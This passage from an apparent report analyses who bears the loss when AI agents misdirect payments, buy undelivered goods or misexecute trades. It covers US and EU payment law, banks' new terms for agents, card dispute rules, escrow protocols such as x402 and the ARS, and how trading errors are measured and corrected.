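Companies get less protection than consumers. An issuer that provides cards to ten or more of a company's employees can agree with the company to drop the $50 limit on the company's liability, though the limit still applies to the employees.

### Business wires

None of the limits described above apply to a small firm that lets an agent pay its suppliers by wire. Goodwin puts business payment orders and all wires under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, state law that is nearly identical across the country. Article 4A's coverage of consumers' wires is less certain, because litigants have argued that the federal Act covers part of an online wire.

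Under Article 4A, who pays depends more on how the bank checked the order than on what the firm wanted. Section 4A-202 lets the bank and the firm agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a code from a separate device. If the procedure is "commercially reasonable" and the bank follows it in good faith, the firm must usually pay even for an order that nobody at the firm authorised. To decide whether a procedure is reasonable, courts consider the firm's usual payments, the wishes it expressed to the bank, the alternatives the bank offered and the procedures that similar banks and customers use.

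In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves took about $589,000 from a builder's account, and the bank recovered part of it. The bank's system had flagged the payments as unusually risky, but nobody acted on the warnings. A federal appeals court found the bank's security procedure unreasonable. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), thieves stole $440,000 from a firm that had declined to have two people approve each payment. Another appeals court left the loss with the firm. A company that lets one agent approve payments alone, by giving it all the company's passwords and codes, looks more like the firm in *Choice Escrow*.

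Section 4A-203 shifts the loss back to the bank if the firm proves that the order came neither from anyone it had entrusted with payments nor from anyone who gained access through a source the firm controlled. The firm cannot use that defence when its own agent sent the money. In the $2,000 case, the agent used valid credentials and passed the checks, so the firm bears the loss.

The firm can reduce this risk in advance, however, because the bank must also comply with any written agreement or instruction that restricts which orders it may accept. If the firm and the bank agree in writing that the agent cannot send more than $500, and the bank accepts a $2,000 order, the bank loses the protection of the security procedure. Section 4A-205 covers orders for too much money or to the wrong recipient. If the firm and the bank have agreed on a procedure for detecting such errors, the firm need not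 pay for an error that the procedure would have caught, provided that the firm followed the procedure and the bank did not. Without such a procedure, the section gives the firm little help.

### The European Union

Under Article 64 of the European Union's 2015 Payment Services Directive, whether a payment is authorised depends on whether the payer consented to it. The directive has no equivalent of the American exception for people to whom the customer gave access. Article 73 requires the bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them to the authorities. Customers must report a problem without undue delay and within 13 months of the payment. Under Article 74, the bank can make the customer bear up to €50 of the loss if somebody used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or login, but a customer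 who acted fraudulently or with gross negligence can bear all of it.

Suppose the bill is €200 and the agent sends €2,000. For most online payments, the bank must require strong authentication, usually two proofs of identity, and tie the approval to a specific amount and payee. If the user's banking app showed €2,000 and the wrong payee, and the user approved without reading, the user consented and bears the loss. The bank cannot use an approval of €200 to the electricity company for the larger payment. If the bank skipped strong authentication, it normally bears the loss of an unauthorised payment, even if the user was careless.

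The difficult case is an agent that has both the user's password and the means to approve payments. The user could argue that they consented only to the €200. The bank could reply that by handing over both, the user either consented to whatever the agent did or was grossly negligent. The bank has the burden of proof, and under Article 72 a record that someone used the right credentials is not necessarily enough to meet it. European users therefore have a better argument than American users, but it is far from certain to succeed.

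European law also requires a company to hold a licence if it starts payments from customers' accounts, a service the directive calls payment initiation. If such a company's agent makes an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer first, so the customer does not have to work out whether the bank or the company made the mistake. The company must then compensate the bank if it was responsible. These rules do not help someone who gives a password to an unlicensed agent running on a home computer.

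If the agent typed the wrong account number, the user may have no right to a refund. Under Article 88, a bank that follows the account number it received has carried out the payment correctly, though it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check that the payee's name matches the account number before the customer authorises a transfer. A mismatch warning could stop the €2,000 payment, but if the agent ignores it, the bank has still met its obligation.

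In November 2025, the European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation, which will replace much of the directive. The regulation has a transition period of more than a year, so the directive still governs payments made in December 2026. The new regulation extends name checks and requires banks to refund customers tricked by fraudsters pretending to be the bank. Britain already makes banks reimburse many victims of such scams. These rules would not cover the €2,000 mistake, because an agent that pays the wrong company by itself has not impersonated anyone.

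### The American banks' new terms

In the second half of November 2026, several large American banks stated that customers are responsible for what their agents do. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) told customers that requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The new section of the agreement, in force since 24 November, is more definite. According to Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), it deems an agent's transactions to have been "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification", and applies to roughly 70 million digital customers.

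Wells Fargo's May agreement already treated a human delegate's transactions as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend", and made customers solely responsible for them unless the law prohibited this. PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk* quotes JPMorgan terms that hold users responsible even when an agent "exceeds the authority you gave it". Bank of America, PNC and Citizens have also changed their terms. Citibank went further than most by making customers responsible even when someone hacks the agent, according to 송 (2026) in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*.

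The banks' main reason is that they neither build these agents nor see their instructions. The Consumer Bankers Association's head of policy compared it to giving a friend a payment card to buy a sandwich and finding that the friend has bought a Tesla, which the customer cannot then ask the bank to refund. Backbase, a banking software company that reports the comparison, says the association also thinks many AI tools have no good way to compensate users and probably have terms that keep disputes out of court, so customers would turn to the bank because nobody else was available. The banks have a fair point about who caused the loss, but the association's argument also implies that a user whom the bank turns away may have nowhere else to go.

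Banks also have reason to settle the matter now because a bank that waits for a court to decide could find that it has been covering agents' mistakes without charging for it. Mike Lozanoff, JPMorgan's head of merchant services, told Payments Dive that it was unclear who must fix a purchase that an agent hallucinated, and that the rules were "not fully formed yet". Representative Bill Foster raised the same legal uncertainty at a congressional hearing in June (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection*, 2026).

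The timing has also drawn criticism, or at least suspicion. Colliander (2026) pointed out in *Bankerna* that the banks tightened their terms for outside agents while building AI assistants of their own. Customers who must pay for every mistake an outside agent makes have a reason to choose the bank's assistant instead. That would benefit the bank, but shared passwords are also a real risk, so it would not show that the terms were only meant to keep out competitors.

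### Whether a contract can remove the protection

American banks cannot use a contract to remove this protection. The CFPB's comments bar any agreement that imposes more liability for an unauthorised transfer than Regulation E allows, and section 914 of the Act voids any waiver of the rights it gives consumers. But these rules cover only transfers that are legally unauthorised. The new terms probably change nothing for the original $2,000 mistake, because the exception for people with access already leaves the loss with the user.

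The terms matter more after a theft. If someone steals the login from the agent's provider and sends $2,000, Regulation E would normally limit the customer's loss to $50 if they report it promptly. Under Citibank's term, the customer would lose the full $2,000. A court would probably refuse to enforce the term, because otherwise any bank could get around the ban on higher liability by declaring every thief's transfer authorised. The bank's best reply is that "actual authority" depends on what the customer agreed to, which includes the terms. But a customer who accepts a bank's standard terms has not knowingly given a stranger permission to take money from the account.

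Terms about notice can conflict with the regulation too. Wells Fargo's May agreement kept treating a delegate's transactions as authorised until the bank had had a "reasonable opportunity to act" on the customer's message, "unless otherwise provided by law". Under Regulation E, a customer gives notice by taking reasonable steps to tell the bank, whether or not the right employee receives the message. If a payment goes out ten minutes after the customer calls, the customer could therefore bear the loss under the agreement but the bank could bear it under the regulation. The regulation prevails, and the agreement's exception allows for this.

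For business wires, section 4A-202 lets the bank and the firm choose the security procedure but mostly prevents them from agreeing to change who bears the loss. In Europe, Article 107 of the 2015 directive bars terms that leave customers worse off than the directive's rules do, except where the directive allows them. Businesses can agree to give up some of these protections.

Even a term that no court would enforce can cost customers money, because someone who reads "at your own risk" may report a theft after the 60-day deadline or not at all. Wells Fargo's agreement sends most disputes to private arbitration and bars class actions, so a customer's argument about whether software is a "person" might never reach a judge or produce a public ruling. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* nevertheless reports that lawyers expect litigation over agents to test the limits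 of consumer protection law.

### Regulators and the provider

Regulators may act before the courts do. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who give agents access to their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026), published on 8 December. The examination does not establish that the terms are unlawful. A state could object to a term as unfair or misleading even if the term only overstated what the customer owes. Federal bank regulators left AI agents out of their guidance for much of 2026, while state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026), published in September.

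Consumers' strongest complaint is that they can decide whether to use an agent and how much money to give it, but cannot inspect the model or correct the fault that turned $200 into $2,000. The bank cannot correct it either. In November 2026, an enforcement attorney from New York told the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reported. This is an opinion about who should pay, not a description of current law.

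The proposal fits the $2,000 mistake well. The instruction was clear, the provider's software did not follow it, and only the provider can fix the software for everyone. The proposal works less well when the instruction is vague. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as the user specified, but with only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable, and the provider could reply that nobody mentioned it. Goodwin says that under present American law, such disputes depend on general principles of agency and on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

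Regulation E might already apply to some agent providers. Section 1005.14 puts the regulation's duties on a company that issues a card or other access device for a consumer's account but does not hold the account and has no agreement with the bank about that access. An agent's own login may count as such a device. If so, a provider that received an instruction for $200 and sent $2,000 might have to correct the error itself. The rule does not mention AI, and many providers could avoid it by making an agreement with the bank or by using the customer's existing password.

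Most users would therefore have to rely on their contract with the provider, and the provider may have disclaimed responsibility or may have no money. The table assumes that the recipient keeps the payment and that the provider pays nothing, except where European law makes a licensed provider repay the bank.

| Regime | Agent told to pay 200 sends 2,000 to the wrong payee | Thief steals the login or card details and sends 2,000 |
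|---|---|---|
| US bank account: Regulation E | User bears $2,000 | User bears $50 if prompt and up to $500 if late, or more after the 60-day deadline; bank bears the rest |
| US credit card: Regulation Z | User probably bears $2,000, unless a dispute with the merchant succeeds | User bears at most $50; issuer or merchant bears the rest |
| US business wire: Article 4A | Firm bears $2,000, unless the bank broke an agreed limit or error check | Firm usually bears $2,000 if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure; otherwise bank bears it |
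| EU bank account: 2015 directive | User bears €2,000 if they approved that payment or were grossly negligent; otherwise bank refunds it and may recover it from a licensed provider | User bears up to €50, or everything after gross negligence; bank bears the rest |

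## What protects a buyer who pays first and receives nothing?

Suppose a user tells an agent to order running shoes. The agent pays $120 with the user's credit card, but the shoes never arrive. The payment was authorised because the agent followed its instructions, so the legal limits on liability for unauthorised payments do not help. The user needs protection against non-delivery, which card networks and American credit card law both provide. Blockchain payments usually have no similar protection, and most proposals to add it use escrow.

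### How a card dispute works

The user complains to the card issuer, usually a bank. If the complaint fits one of the network's categories, the issuer sends the payment back to the acquirer, the bank or processor that handles the shop's card payments. According to Visa's 2024 guidelines for merchants, the acquirer then deducts the $120 from the shop's account. A shop that cannot answer the complaint bears the loss, but if its account is empty, the acquirer does. The acquirer's liability matters most when the shop was a sham, because its owners have probably emptied the account. It also gives acquirers a reason to vet shops before accepting them.

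Suppose the agent paid on 1 March and the shop promised delivery by 15 March. Visa's rule gives the issuer 120 days from the last date the user expected the shoes, so until 13 July, to dispute the payment, according to *Services Not Provided or Merchandise Not Received 13.1*, a summary by the software company Quavo. If the shop never named a date, the issuer must wait 15 days after the payment before it acts. Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language* mentions an outer limit of 540 days after the payment if the shop has gone bankrupt. Mastercard also counts 120 days from the promised date, according to Quavo's *Goods or Services Not Provided*, but lets the issuer act immediately if it learns that the shop has closed.

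The shop can fight the dispute with proof that the cardholder or another authorised person received the shoes, that the delivery date has not passed, or that the user cancelled the order first. Chargeflow's *Visa Chargeback Dispute Rules, Fees & Time Limits* (2025) gives a response time of 30 days. If the two sides still disagree after another round, they can ask Visa to decide, which costs $600. If the loser pays that fee, the shop would lose $120 by giving up and $720 by fighting and losing, so it should go to Visa only if it is more than 83% sure of winning. Most disputes over a pair of shoes will therefore end with the first exchange of evidence.

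An agent can complicate that evidence. Suppose it buys a $120 software licence, the shop sends the code to an e-mail address that only the agent reads, and the agent then loses the code. The user receives nothing, but the shop can prove that it sent the code where the agent asked. The user would probably lose the dispute and have to complain to the agent's provider instead.

### Rights under Regulation Z

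A card network can change its own rules, but American credit card users also have rights under federal law. CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* counts a charge for undelivered goods as a billing error. The user must notify the issuer in writing within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. If the statement went out on 31 March, the deadline is 30 May, about six weeks before Visa's. The difference is larger for purchases made far in advance. If an agent buys a ticket in March for an October concert and the organiser disappears in September, the federal deadline has long passed, but the network's 120 days would run from the concert date.

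The issuer must settle the dispute within two billing cycles and no later than 90 days after the notice. It may credit the user's account in the meantime but does not have to. The user need not pay the $120 during the investigation, and the issuer cannot report the user to a credit bureau for withholding it. For a credit card user, this is nearly as good as a provisional refund, since the money has not yet left the user's bank account. After the investigation deadline, the issuer cannot take back a credit, even if it then finds proof that the shoes arrived.

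Before rejecting a claim of non-delivery, the issuer must investigate and find that the shop delivered, mailed or sent the goods as agreed. This might not protect the user if the shop posted a parcel correctly and a thief took it from the doorstep. Visa's guidelines are better for the user here because they call for proof from the shop that somebody received the goods.

The billing-error rule also covers goods that arrive late, in the wrong quantity or at the wrong address, but not complaints about the quality of goods the user has accepted. For those, Regulation Z has a separate rule on "claims or defenses", which lets the user raise most complaints against the issuer that they could have raised against the shop. According to the CFPB, the user must first have tried to settle the matter with the shop and, with a few exceptions, the purchase must have cost more than $50 and taken place in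 the user's own state or within 100 miles of home. State law decides where an online purchase took place, so users can't easily tell in advance whether they meet the location condition. The right covers only what the user still owes on the purchase, so a user who has already paid the card bill can't use it.

Debit card users have neither of these rights. NAFCU's *Disputed Territory* (2020), written for American credit unions, points out that Regulation E has no equivalent rule for undelivered goods. A debit card user can still start a dispute under the card network's rules, but the $120 has already left their account.

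Credit card users can also lose the billing-error right by first moving money into a separate payment account. Under the CFPB's comments, the right applies only if the card is charged at the time of the purchase and for the same amount. If a user moves $200 from a credit card to a payment account on Monday and the agent spends $120 of it on Thursday, the right doesn't cover that purchase. This conflicts with one of the simplest ways to limit an agent's losses, which is to give it a small separate balance.

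### Marketplace guarantees

Large marketplaces often promise refunds themselves. Under eBay's Money Back Guarantee, a buyer can report a missing item up to 30 days after the latest expected delivery date. The seller then has three business days to solve the problem, after which the buyer can ask eBay to step in. eBay can refund the buyer and recover the money from the seller, whose payouts it controls.

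This is usually faster than a card dispute and can cover debit card payments too. But the guarantee doesn't cover payments made outside eBay. If a seller persuades an agent to pay elsewhere for a 10% discount on a $120 item, the user saves $12 but loses eBay's protection for the $108 paid. An agent instructed to find the lowest price has no reason to refuse the offer unless someone has told it what the guarantee is worth.

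### Paying inside a web request

The x402 protocol, which builds the payment into a web request, suits agents that make thousands of tiny purchases, such as a share price for two cents. If the server takes the payment and returns an error, the user loses two cents, and the agent can buy from someone else next time. The losses become noticeable only if the agent keeps trying, as 5,000 failed attempts overnight would cost the user $100.

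x402 is a poor fit for buying a $50 market report that takes a day to write. The server has the money before the user has seen any of the report, and x402 has no step for refunding it. Hua and colleagues stress that x402 carries out payments and is not an escrow standard, so holding money until a condition is met requires additional software. Circle, which issues the dollar-backed token USDC, makes the same point about payments in such tokens generally, comparing them to cash.

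Buying the tokens with a card doesn't extend the card's protection to what the agent buys with them. Since October 2024, Visa has let a seller of cryptocurrency defend itself against a non-receipt claim by showing that the tokens reached the wallet address the cardholder supplied. The blockchain's public record of the transfer can serve as evidence. If a user buys $50 of tokens by card and the agent spends them on a report that never comes, the token seller has delivered what it sold, and the provider who kept the $50 wasn't part of the card payment.

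### The fee procedure in the ARS

Under the ARS, the provider of the $50 report would not receive the money until somebody had checked the report. The procedure for the service fee has five steps:

1. The user and the provider agree on the job and sign the agreement. It specifies the task, the fee, the deadlines, the tests the result must pass and the way somebody will check them. The system computes a hash of the agreement, a short code that would change if anyone altered a word, and every later step must refer to it.
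2. The user pays the $50 into escrow. The provider can see that the money is there but cannot take it.
3. The provider does the work and submits a signed reference to the finished report.
4. An evaluator compares the report with the agreement and records a pass or a fail. The choice of evaluator and the evidence they need are a large problem of their own.
5. The escrow account pays the $50 to the provider after a pass, or returns it to the user after a fail.

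Suppose the agreement is for a report on the Canadian electric bicycle market, including last year's sales for ten named companies, due by five o'clock on Friday. If the provider submits a complete report on Thursday, the evaluator passes it and the provider receives $50. The provider waits a little longer for the money than if it had been paid in advance, and the user gets what they paid for.

If nothing has arrived by Friday evening, the user should get the $50 back, but the ARS does not specify how. Once the user has locked the fee, the only next step in the fee procedure is the provider's submission, and evaluation cannot begin without it, so a provider who disappears could leave the money stuck. Either party can cancel a job if the agreement permits it, but the rules for unwinding a cancelled job deal with the provider's deposit and the underwriter's premium and do not mention the fee.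 Hua and colleagues leave deadlines to the agreement, which is reasonable for choosing the date but less so for deciding what happens after it. The user should insist on a clause that returns the fee automatically if the provider has submitted nothing by the deadline. A similar clause should cover an evaluator who never answers.

Defective delivery is harder to settle fairly because the fee procedure only lets the evaluator pass or fail the whole job. Suppose the report arrives on time but has sales figures for only seven of the ten companies. If the evaluator passes it, the user pays the full $50 for an incomplete report. If the evaluator fails it, the provider gets nothing for work that may have been worth $35 to the user, who may well have a copy already. The parties could avoid this by splitting the work into ten $5 jobs, one per company, but then they would need ten agreements and ten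 evaluations.

A credit card user who bought the same defective report might be able to treat the missing companies as a billing error, because the provider delivered something different from what it had promised. If the user accepted the report and then found that the figures were poor, the billing-error rule would not apply. The claims-and-defences rule would not apply either, because the price has to be more than $50 and the report cost exactly $50. The user would have to rely on Visa's own category for defective or misdescribed goods and services, which covers complaints about quality.

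### Other escrow designs for agents

The ARS fee procedure closely resembles the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP) from Virtuals, a company that runs a blockchain platform for AI agents. In ACP, a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money, takes the parties from agreement to payment into escrow and then to evaluation. Hua and co-authors, one of whom works on ACP, present the fee escrow as following the pattern of earlier systems such as ACP. Parties can also run the ARS without a blockchain, for example through ordinary signed messages to a company that holds the money. The ARS mainly adds a separate procedure for entrusted funds, which ACP does not insure. For a $50 report with no entrusted funds, a user would notice little difference between the two.

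Several other projects add refunds to existing payment systems. Circle's Refund Protocol holds a token payment for a fixed period, during which an arbiter can order a refund. The seller can withdraw the money early if the parties agree, which helps the seller's cash flow but removes the buyer's protection. In a sample application for Circle's Arc blockchain, an AI model compares a freelancer's work with the agreed criteria, and the contract then pays the freelancer or refunds the client. ETHGlobal's *X402R&D*, a project from a programming competition, would add partial refunds and neutral arbiters to x402.

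Two proposals are Internet-Drafts, documents that anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards. AlgoVoi's *x402-refund-receipt* (2026) defines a standard record of a full, partial or rejected refund, but not how to decide on the refund. *ADRP* (2026) sets out a process for deciding. An agent that notices a problem can raise a flag, which lapses unless the user confirms it in time. The user can then file a formal dispute for a fee, and an arbitrator can release the escrowed money, refund it or split it. For the report with seven companies out of ten, the arbitrator could award the provider $35 and return $15. The filing fee discourages frivolous complaints, but it would also discourage honest ones over small sums. If filing cost $20 and the user could not recover it, the user would lose money by disputing the missing $15.

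Reliable figures on the use of these systems are hard to find. Nobody seems to have published the most useful one, the share of escrowed jobs that end in a refund. The security of the code is also a concern. OpenZeppelin (2026) warned in August that many of the new standards for agent payments were still drafts with limited auditing. The company sells smart contract audits, so it has an interest in saying this, but a bug in an escrow contract could cost users far more than a few missing reports would.

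### Why the two sides need somebody to trust

Exchanging the report and the money directly would be cheaper, but no procedure can guarantee a fair exchange without a third party that both the user and the provider trust. Computer scientists call an exchange fair if either both sides get what the other promised or neither gets anything. Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved in 1999 that this guarantee requires a trusted third party.

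If the buyer and seller take turns sending what they owe, at some point one of them will have everything it wants while the other is still waiting. The side that has everything can then stop without sending the rest. Agreeing to send at the same moment doesn't help, because either side can pretend to send and then wait to see what arrives.

Pagnia and Gärtner's proof uses an older result about computers that have to agree on a decision. No procedure can guarantee agreement if one computer may crash and messages may take any amount of time to arrive. A procedure for perfectly fair exchange without a trusted participant would let the computers reach agreement under those conditions, so it cannot exist. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved a similar result, that fair exchange requires a participant that everyone trusts in advance even when messages arrive on time.

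Paying in small instalments reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. If the user pays $1 for each page of a 50-page report, a provider who disappears can take at most $1 without delivering. This works well for a stream of share prices, but less well for a report whose value lies mostly in the recommendations on the last page.

A third party solves the problem by acting as an intermediary. In an example from Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, two strangers want to reveal their identities to each other at the same time. Each gives a digital identity card to the third party, which forwards the cards once it has both. The ARS holds the $50 in this way, but it does not specify whether the user sees the report before the evaluator has decided. A provider worried about users who read the report and then complain would want the evaluator to hold the report as well.

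The third party does not have to handle every exchange. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an "optimistic" procedure in which it steps in only if somebody cheats or a computer crashes. Card payments work roughly this way, since the shop normally gets its money before delivery is proven and the network intervenes only after a complaint. Visa (2026) reports that it processed 106 million disputes of all kinds in 2025. It carries well over 200 billion payments a year, so fewer than one in 2,000 led to a dispute. Holding all the others in escrow would have delayed a lot of money for little benefit. However, the card system can wait for complaints because the acquirer can usually take the money back from the shop. With a blockchain payment, there is nobody to recover the money from once the provider has moved it.

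A smart contract can serve as the third party if both sides trust its code. It is good at holding money and applying rules, but it can use only data that is on the blockchain or that someone supplies. It cannot itself check what is in a parcel or whether a market report is any good.

### Deposits from both sides

Double-deposit escrow aims to deter cheating without a judge by making it expensive. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) describes a simple version for physical goods. For a $50 item, the seller locks up $100, and the buyer locks up the $50 price plus a $50 deposit. When the buyer confirms delivery, the buyer gets $50 back and the seller gets $150. Without confirmation, all $200 stays locked. The paper proves that the contract works correctly if both parties follow the procedure to the end, but it doesn't prove that they will.

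A buyer who has received the item has a good reason to confirm delivery, because confirming releases their $50. But if the seller sends nothing, the buyer can refuse to confirm and lose $100, or falsely confirm and lose only $50. A seller who expects the buyer to take the smaller loss can keep the price without delivering anything. So the contract deters a dishonest seller only if buyers are angry enough to pay an extra $50 to punish one. Many people might be, but an agent told to minimise its user's losses would probably confirm.

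*Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) avoids this problem for digital goods by letting the contract check complaints itself. The seller puts down a deposit, then the buyer pays the price and a deposit. The seller sends a key that unlocks the file. If the buyer complains, the contract compares the file with a hash of the correct one. It returns the buyer's deposit if the complaint is valid and the seller's if it is not.

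The table compares the two contracts for a file that is priced at $50, is worth $80 to the buyer and costs the seller $20 to supply. In both, the buyer's deposit is $50 and the seller's is $100. The figures for the contract with the hash check are based on the assumptions that a buyer who makes a valid complaint also gets the $50 payment back and that neither side receives the other's lost deposit.

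| What happens | Confirmation only | Hash check |
|---|---|---|
| Seller delivers, buyer is honest | Buyer +$30, seller +$30 | Buyer +$30, seller +$30 |
| Seller delivers, buyer refuses to confirm or complains falsely | Buyer −$20, seller −$120 | Buyer −$20, seller +$30 |
| Seller cheats, buyer refuses to confirm or complains | Buyer −$100, seller −$100 | Buyer $0, seller −$100 |
| Seller cheats, buyer confirms or stays silent | Buyer −$50, seller +$50 | Buyer −$50, seller +$50 |

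With the hash check, a cheated buyer is better off complaining, so the seller can expect to lose $100 by cheating. A false complaint costs the buyer $50 and doesn't harm the seller. With confirmation only, a spiteful or careless buyer can cost an honest seller $120.

The hash check needs a hash of the correct file before the sale. That is possible for a film or an existing dataset, but not for a market report that the provider has not written yet. Even for an existing file, the hash proves only that the buyer received that file. If the seller supplied the hash of a worthless report, the contract would reject the buyer's complaint. Most of the work people pay agents to do is made to order, so it still needs an evaluator.

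### What escrow costs

The most obvious cost of escrow is that the provider has to wait for its money. If a provider completes 100 reports a day at $50 each and every fee stays in escrow for a week, $35,000 of its earnings is locked up at any time. Borrowing at 10% a year to cover the gap would cost only about ten cents per report. A small provider that cannot borrow may have more trouble, since it has to pay for computing power before it receives any fees.

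Requiring deposits from both sides locks up even more money. Under the simple double-deposit contract, each $50 sale locks up $200 instead of $50, and the same provider would need $70,000 of its own for deposits. Buyers would also have to put up twice the price. People buying a $50 report from a company they know would be unlikely to accept this, and many would prefer to pay by card.

False complaints from buyers are a more serious risk for providers than the delay. A provider cannot take back a digital report, so a user who wins a refund can keep using it. Under the ARS, the evaluator may reject a false complaint, but if the evaluator mistakenly accepts it, the provider has worked for nothing. Shops that accept cards face the same risk and can lose both the payment and the goods, according to Visa's guidelines. An escrow account protects the provider from a user who cannot or will not pay,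 because the money is deposited before the work begins, but it does not protect either side from a wrong decision about the work.

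## When is a bad trade a misexecuted trade, and who pays for it?

When an agent buys the wrong shares, the user still receives something, often at a fair price, so the refunds available for a missing parcel do not suit this case. The shares may also have gained or lost value since the purchase. Working out what the mistake cost means comparing the trade the agent made with the one the user ordered.

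### Seven ways to get an order wrong

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy 100 shares of ROAR, an invented company, today for no more than $50 each. The shares cost $50 that day and $47 the next afternoon. An agent that followed the instruction has lost the user $300 by then, and nobody has to repay it, because the user chose that risk. The table compares this faithful trade with seven misexecutions. Each result is the user's gain or loss compared with not trading.

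| What the agent did | Instructed trade | Actual trade | Misexecution loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the order | −$300 | −$300 | $0 |
| Wrong size: bought 1,000 shares at $50 | −$300 | −$3,000 | $2,700 |
| Wrong share: bought 100 of HMNI at $50, now worth $44 | −$300 | −$600 | $300 |
| Wrong direction: sold 100 ROAR shares the user already owned, at $50 | −$300 | +$300 | −$600 (a gain) |
| Wrong price: paid $52 | −$300 | −$500 | $200 |
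| Wrong time: bought the next morning at $48 | −$300 | −$100 | −$200 (a gain) |
| Duplicate: bought 100 shares at $50 twice | −$300 | −$600 | $300 |
| No permission: bought 100 shares at $50 when asked only for research | $0 | −$300 | $300 |

The last column comes from a simple formula:

misexecution loss = result of the instructed trade − result of the actual trade

When the agent buys 1,000 shares instead of 100, the user loses $3,000. The instructed trade would have lost $300 anyway, so the mistake caused $2,700 of the loss. The total loss alone would be a poor guide, because the trade the user instructed and the trade made without permission both lose $300, but the user accepted the risk only in the first case.

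A bad strategy is not a misexecution either, if the user approved it. One of the sample instructions in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* is to buy $100 of ROAR every time the price falls by 2% or more in a day. If the price falls by 2% on 15 trading days in a row, the agent spends $1,500 and the user is down about $193. The misexecution loss is zero, even if the agent suggested the strategy. If the agent had bought $200 of shares each time, the user would be down about $386, half of it due to misexecution.

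### Choosing the price and the moment

The instructed trade never took place, so somebody has to estimate its result. This is easy for a wrong size or a duplicate, because the agent's purchase shows what the shares cost. It is harder when the agent breaks a price limit. If the agent paid $52 and ROAR was on sale at $50 later that day, the mistake cost $200. But if ROAR did not reach $50 until the next day, after the order had expired, the user would have bought nothing, and the whole $500 is misexecution loss. Even if the price reached exactly $50 in time, the order might not have gone through, because other buyers may have been ahead in the queue.

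The size of the loss also depends on the date used to value the extra shares. Suppose the user learns of the 900 extra shares when the price is $47, waits for a recovery, and finally sells at $40. The loss on the extra shares is $9,000, but $6,300 of that arose because the user waited. Courts generally refuse compensation for losses that the injured party could reasonably have avoided. A contract could apply the same principle by valuing the extra shares at the first moment when the user knew of the mistake and could have sold them. It should also count the cost of selling. If the user sells all 900 shares at once and gets an average of $46.95 each, the loss grows by $45.

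### When the mistake makes money

If the price rises to $53 instead, the instructed trade gains $300 and the actual trade gains $3,000. Few users would complain about the extra $2,700. But if the user keeps such gains while the provider repays the losses, and a $3 rise and a $3 fall are equally likely, mistakenly buying 900 extra shares is worth $1,350 to the user on average, all at the provider's expense. Some users might then write instructions that an agent could easily misread.

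American agency law gives the user only some of this advantage. A person can usually adopt an unauthorised trade afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. But they must adopt or reject the whole trade, and they can't wait to see which way the price moves. Courts have often treated a customer's silence after receiving a trade confirmation as acceptance of the trade.

The simplest contract rule is that whoever bears the losses from a mistake also keeps the gains. The provider would then take the $2,700 profit, which many users would resent because the agent made it with their money. A compromise is to let users keep gains but subtract them from later claims. If an agent misreads a standing instruction for two weeks, gaining $5,000 on some trades and losing $6,000 on others, the provider would pay the user $1,000 instead of $6,000.

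### How brokers correct their own mistakes

Suppose the user had phoned a human broker, who misheard "100" as "1,000". According to CertFuel's *Clearly Erroneous Transactions*, a training video for securities exams, a firm corrects its own trade error with a "cancel/rebill". It cancels the wrong trade on the customer's account and bills the customer for the right one. The 900 extra shares normally go into the firm's error account, and the firm bears the $2,700 loss when it sells them. The seller on the other side of the trade isn't affected.

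Rules from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees American brokers, require a supervisor at the firm to approve and record a transfer to an error account. Without that check, a broker could relabel a customer's profitable trades as errors and keep them, or move its own bad trades into a customer's account.

This practice helps the user only if the mistake was the broker's. If an outside agent mistakenly submits an order for 1,000 shares and the broker carries it out correctly, the broker sees no error to correct.

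### Why wrong orders at fair prices stand

Exchanges and FINRA can void a "clearly erroneous" trade, which returns the shares and the money to their original owners. But the test depends almost entirely on price. According to the Federal Register (2010), exchanges would break a trade only if its price was far enough from a reference price, usually the last sale. A mistaken order for ten times too many shares would therefore stand if it was filled at the reference price.

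American retail brokers send many of their customers' orders to trading firms that fill them away from the exchanges, where FINRA's version of the rule applies. Under FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a trade outside normal market hours (9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. in New York) is clearly erroneous if the price differs from the reference price by at least:

- 20% for shares priced at up to $25
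- 10% for shares priced above $25 and up to $50
- 6% for shares priced above $50

If ROAR last sold at $50, an agent trading overnight would have to pay $55 or more before FINRA would normally void the purchase. If it paid $54.90 for 1,000 shares, the user would have overpaid by $4,900 and the trade would probably stand. Voiding cancels the whole trade, so a user who wanted 100 shares and got 1,000 at $56 would be left with none.

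Most trades made during normal hours can't be reviewed. The Limit Up-Limit Down system, introduced in 2013, blocks trades outside a moving price band, typically 5% or 10% either side of the recent average for shares above $3. FINRA (2022) therefore limited its reviews mainly to cases where the bands were missing or failed, or where trading should have been halted. A FINRA officer generally has to act within 30 minutes of learning of the trade, and the customer has no right to demand a review.

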